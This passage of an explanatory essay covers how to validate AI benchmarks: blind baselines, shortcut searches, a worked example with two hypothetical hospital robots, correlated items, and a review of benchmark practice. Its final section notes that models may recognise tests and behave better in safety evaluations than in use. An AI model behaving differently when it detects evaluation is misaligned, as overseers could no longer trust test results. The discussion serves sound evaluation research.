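It also helps to read the answers models give without the images. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) found that many of the scores that held up without images came from models repeating a single answer that happened to be correct often. Changing how often each answer is correct would remove this shortcut.

### Searching for shortcuts by machine

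An ordinary blind baseline finds only the questions a model can already answer without the picture. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, also measured what a model could learn from the test's own patterns. They divided a benchmark's questions into five parts, trained a text-only model on four and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until they had tested on every part.

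On VSI-Bench, which asks about videos of rooms, the training raised the model's blind score by 17.9 points. The patterns were often crude. More than half of the counting questions had the answer "2". In CV-Bench, another benchmark, some questions ask which of two objects is closer to the camera. Books were the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that included them.

An ordinary blind test can miss this weakness. The untrained model's blind score was almost the same on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions (25.5 out of 100) as on MMStar (24.2), a benchmark whose designers had removed questions that models could answer blind. Training then added 13.6 points on VSI-Bench but only 5.4 on MMStar. On MMMU, a set of questions that call for expert knowledge, training added almost nothing, but GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without the pictures, presumably from general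 knowledge. Designers therefore need to run blind tests both before and after training.

New questions don't solve the problem if they come from the same generator. Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 new questions made with VSI-Bench's templates. Its score rose by 20.4 points with the videos and by 18.8 points without them. The model had mostly learned which answers the templates tend to produce. It wasn't recalling answers, because none of the new questions was in the test.

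Removing the most predictable questions helped somewhat. After the researchers cut 54% of VSI-Bench, the trained model's score fell from 44.7 to 32.0 without the videos and from 57.1 to 48.7 with them. The gap widened from 12.4 to 16.7 points, whereas removing the same number of questions at random left it at 12.4 on average. But they removed 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction and only 2.3% of the easy ones. The shorter test has fewer shortcuts but measures a different mix of skills, which is a drawback if the original mix was chosen carefully.

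### Two delivery robots

Two hypothetical hospital robots, A and B, show how the controls can change a verdict. Each robot makes 50 runs in each of four conditions. In the standard condition, a nurse asks for the delivery that the robot usually makes from that starting point. In the second, she rewords the request. In the third, she changes only the destination. In the fourth, the robot gets no instruction, and the tester counts a success if it goes to the usual room.

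A score from 50 runs is only an estimate, so the table includes a 95% Wilson interval for each one. The formula is

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of successful runs, n is the number of runs, and z is 1.96. The simpler formula that most textbooks teach first, p ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n), works badly when successes are rare. For 3 successes in 50, it gives a range of −0.6% to 12.6%, but a success rate can't be negative. The Wilson interval for the same data is 2% to 16%.

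| Condition | Robot A | 95% interval | Robot B | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 45 of 50 (90%) | 79–96% | 35 of 50 (70%) | 56–81% |
| Reworded instruction | 44 of 50 (88%) | 76–94% | 34 of 50 (68%) | 54–79% |
| New destination, same scene | 3 of 50 (6%) | 2–16% | 33 of 50 (66%) | 52–78% |
| Instruction withheld | 43 of 50 (86%) | 74–93% | 4 of 50 (8%) | 3–19% |

Robot A is probably better at the standard delivery, since a difference of ten runs in fifty is unlikely to be due to chance. It also copes well with rewording. A tester who had only these results would buy robot A.

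The odds formula shows that A's successes are weak evidence that it follows instructions. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that the nurse's instruction reached the robot, then sees one standard delivery succeed. For robot A, the likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.86, or about 1.05, so the success raises the probability that the instruction arrived from 50% to 51%. For robot B, the ratio is 0.70 / 0.08, or 8.75, so the probability rises to 90%.

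These ratios are uncertain because the success rates are uncertain. But even if we use the ends of the intervals that most favour A and least favour B, A's ratio is only 1.3 (0.956 / 0.738), while B's is 3.0 (0.563 / 0.188). A success by robot B is therefore still better evidence than a success by A.

Changing the destination resolves most of the remaining uncertainty. If a robot follows instructions, it should do about as well with a new room as with the usual one, provided that it can get there. Robot B does, with 33 successes for the new room and 35 for the usual one. Robot A's successes fall from 45 to 3. Before concluding that A ignores its instructions, the tester should check that it can reach the new rooms, for example by giving it their positions on its map. She should also check where the 47 failed runs ended. If most ended at the usual room, A drove well but went to the wrong room.

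Robot B fails in 15 to 17 of 50 runs in each test where it gets an instruction, whether or not the request is familiar. That pattern suggests a problem with driving or with handling the parcel. So B has the lower standard score, but there is much better evidence that it follows instructions. A hospital that always sends its parcels to one room should still prefer A.

Models that answer questions about pictures can differ in a similar way. In *To See or To Please* (2026), Molmo2-4B answered 71.3% of questions correctly and LLaVA-NeXT-7B answered 68.1%. But in the blind condition, Molmo2 used a shortcut 99.4% of the time and LLaVA-NeXT only 14.2%. LLaVA-NeXT's low rate suggests that it relied on the picture. Molmo2's high rate is harder to interpret, because a model that will answer without a picture may still use one when it is available. Changing the picture so that the right answer changes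 would test this directly, as the new destination did for the robots.

### When a hundred items count as one

Robot B's 33 deliveries to new rooms shouldn't be treated as independent pieces of evidence, because they could all have succeeded for the same wrong reason. If all the new destinations happened to have their lights on, for example, a robot that just drove towards the light could succeed again and again. If the runs were independent, their likelihood ratios would multiply to more than 10^22 in favour of a robot that follows instructions with a 70% success rate over one that succeeds 8% of the time, which is more confidence than anyone should have.

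A small calculation shows what a shared shortcut does to the evidence. Suppose that a system with the ability passes every item. A system without it has the shortcut with probability s, in which case it also passes every item. Otherwise it passes each item by luck with probability g. Then

P(n passes | no ability) = s + (1 − s) × g^n

and the likelihood ratio of n passes is 1 divided by this. As n grows, g^n shrinks towards zero but s stays where it is, so the ratio can never exceed 1/s. With s = 0.2 and g = 0.5, the results are:

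| Items passed | Likelihood ratio | Probability of ability, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 62% |
| 10 | 4.98 | 83% |
| 100 | 5.00 | 83% |

The last 90 items add almost nothing, but one item on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer would add far more. If the system passes both that item and the first ten, only a very lucky guesser could have matched it, and the ratio rises from about 5 to 2,560. This calculation assumes only one shortcut, so 2,560 is too high for most real tests.

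Survey statisticians have a formula for the same problem when items are only partly alike:

effective number of items = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ measures how strongly results on different items are correlated, from 0 for independent items to 1 for items that are always passed or failed together. A hundred items with ρ = 0.1 give about as much information as nine independent ones, and with ρ = 1 they give only as much as one. A tester should report how many templates, scenes or buildings a test contains, and compute the test's margin of error from differences between those groups.

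### Do different tests of one ability agree?

Another way to avoid a shared shortcut is to test the same ability with quite different tasks. Tests of one ability should agree with one another, which psychologists call convergent validity. They should also agree less well with tests of other abilities, which is called discriminant validity. If scores on one mathematics test predict scores on another no better than they predict scores in geography, there is little reason to think the tests measure anything specifically mathematical.

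Tests of the same ability can disagree, even when the ability is fairly narrow. Porada (2025), in *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, studied tests of whether a program can tell that two expressions refer to the same thing, as "Robert" and "he" do in "Robert woke up at 9 a.m. before he went to school". Different benchmarks ranked the same models differently, partly because they defined the task differently. A claim that one model is better than another at this skill therefore needs to name the test.

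*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis from Oxford, tries to put numbers on this kind of agreement. Its starting point is factor analysis, which explains many scores by a few underlying abilities:

scores = weights × abilities + errors

The weights describe how much each test depends on each ability. The thesis applies several versions of this model to the scores of 4,395 language models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. The simplest version produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the shared variation. This factor resembled general intelligence but also tracked the language models' parameter counts. The thesis's own version, the structured capabilities model, treats size as a cause of the abilities and assumes that scores rise with ability along an S-shaped curve. It produced three substantial factors, which accounted for 41%,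 36% and 14%.

The thesis concludes that the dominant factor was mainly a stand-in for model size, but its own results cast doubt on this. A version with the S-shaped curve but without model size split the variation almost identically, into 41%, 37% and 14%. The curve therefore seems to have broken up the dominant factor whether or not size was included.

The thesis also tested whether the estimated abilities could predict scores on a task left out of the analysis. The average squared error was 1.16 for the structured model and 1.47 for the best earlier method, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Predictions from size alone were much worse, at 3.56. All the tasks were multiple-choice questions from one collection, so the factors may not carry over to other kinds of test.

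Factor analysis has a more basic limit as a guard against imitation, because it doesn't show why test scores correlate. If the answers to two mathematics tests have leaked, models that memorised them will do well on both, and the scores will correlate even though neither test measures mathematical ability.

### Finding the part that failed

Overall success rates don't show which part of a system needs repair. Researchers can find out by supplying the correct output of one part, as some did when they gave models a finished map.

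Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, automated this kind of diagnosis for robots that follow route instructions through simulated buildings. At each step, their method, CanTest, checks the robot's perception, memory, planning and choice of next action separately, each against a reference answer. An image-labelling program supplies the objects in view, a log supplies what the robot has already passed, and a route-finder with the full map supplies the best path. An action counts as correct if it follows the robot's own latest plan.

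Most trips contain several errors, and many of them do no harm. To find the ones that matter, CanTest works through a failed trip as follows:

1. It takes one error and replaces it with the correct output.
2. It lets the robot carry on from that point.
3. If the trip now succeeds, it counts the error as a cause of the failure.
4. If several errors qualify, it blames the earliest.

Suppose a robot has to go through a green door but labels the door brown. It then has no green door in memory, so it plans a route to the far end of the corridor. Correcting either the label or the later plan might prevent the failure, but the label counts as the cause under the rule.

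Replacing the output of the part CanTest identified as faulty corrected between 81% and 97% of the failures in trips by three navigation systems. This is reassuring, but it isn't independent proof that CanTest identifies the right part, because it identifies a part as faulty only when a correction has already worked once.

The method will also miss the causes of some failures. If a robot misreads the door and would later have stopped in the wrong place anyway, correcting either error alone won't save the trip, so neither counts as a cause. A route-finder with the full map also has information the robot couldn't have had, so even if the route-finder's plan saves the trip, the robot's own plan may have been sensible given what it had seen. Chen, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs such an expert and that they have tried it only in simulation. For a real building, people would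 have to supply many of the reference answers.

### How common are these checks?

*Measuring what Matters* gives the best available picture of how researchers design benchmarks for language models. It started with 46,114 papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened out those that were clearly off topic. Experts read the remaining 522 and kept 445.

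The 29 reviewers answered 21 questions about each benchmark, covering what it claimed to measure, its tasks, its scoring and the conclusions its designers drew. Most papers had only one main reviewer. When two people reviewed the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so the percentages are approximate.

Almost every paper had a weakness somewhere. The commonest included these:

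- About 22% of the papers did not define the ability they meant to measure. Of the definitions that the others gave, nearly half were contested.
- Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.
- Only 16% of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models.
- Only 53% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to measure, and 32% included a comparison with people.

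The review recommends that test designers define the ability, measure nothing else, choose representative items, acknowledge the limits of reused material, prepare for contamination, compare models with proper statistics, analyse errors, and justify the claim that the test is valid. Its example of why representative items matter is AIME, a school mathematics competition that bans calculators. AIME questions use numbers that are easy to handle, so a model's score on them won't predict how well it performs with larger numbers.

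The review also applies its advice to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems whose names and numbers researchers later changed. It finds the benchmark generally valid as a test of school mathematics, but less clearly valid as a test of "logical reasoning". It recommends adding reworded and secret questions, and having the scoring program do the arithmetic so that a multiplication error doesn't count as a failure to reason.

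This advice is sound, but the checklists cover how to run a test better than how to catch an imitation. They include rewording and checks for contamination, but not a blind baseline or a counterfactual change, the two conditions that separated robot A from robot B. A benchmark could meet every item and still give robot A the higher score. The review also leaves out tests that AI companies publish without peer review, and it stops at 2024, so current practice may be better or worse.

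### What the controls can't rule out

Any published test, including its controls, can end up in training data. Once developers read that a robot fails when the destination changes, they can add such cases to its training. The robot may learn to follow instructions if the new cases are varied, but it may learn only the test if they closely match it. Keeping some items secret helps, but it can also make errors in the test harder for outsiders to find. Outside researchers found that one robot benchmark had been sending the original instruction instead of the new one, and they could find this because the benchmark's code was public.

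A control also excludes only the shortcuts it targets. Designers of image benchmarks have long removed questions with known giveaways, such as implausible wrong options. Asadi and colleagues argue that models also exploit patterns that people reading the questions wouldn't notice, including traces left by the language models that helped to write them. Automated searches like the one by Brown and colleagues can find some of these patterns, but when a search finds none, a stronger model might still find some. Testers therefore can't complete step 2 of the procedure, the list of ways to pass without the ability, and can only add to it when somebody discovers a new way.

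Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested. Asadi and colleagues found that naming the benchmark in the prompt raised models' accuracy significantly, probably because the models had learned the benchmark's patterns from material online. In safety tests, the worry is that a model might behave better than it would in use. A control can make a test easier to recognise, because a missing picture or a request with no destination is unusual in real life. Testers can make their scenes resemble ordinary work and compare the results with records of actual use. They can also read a model's reasoning for signs that it may have recognised the test, though some models reveal little of their reasoning.
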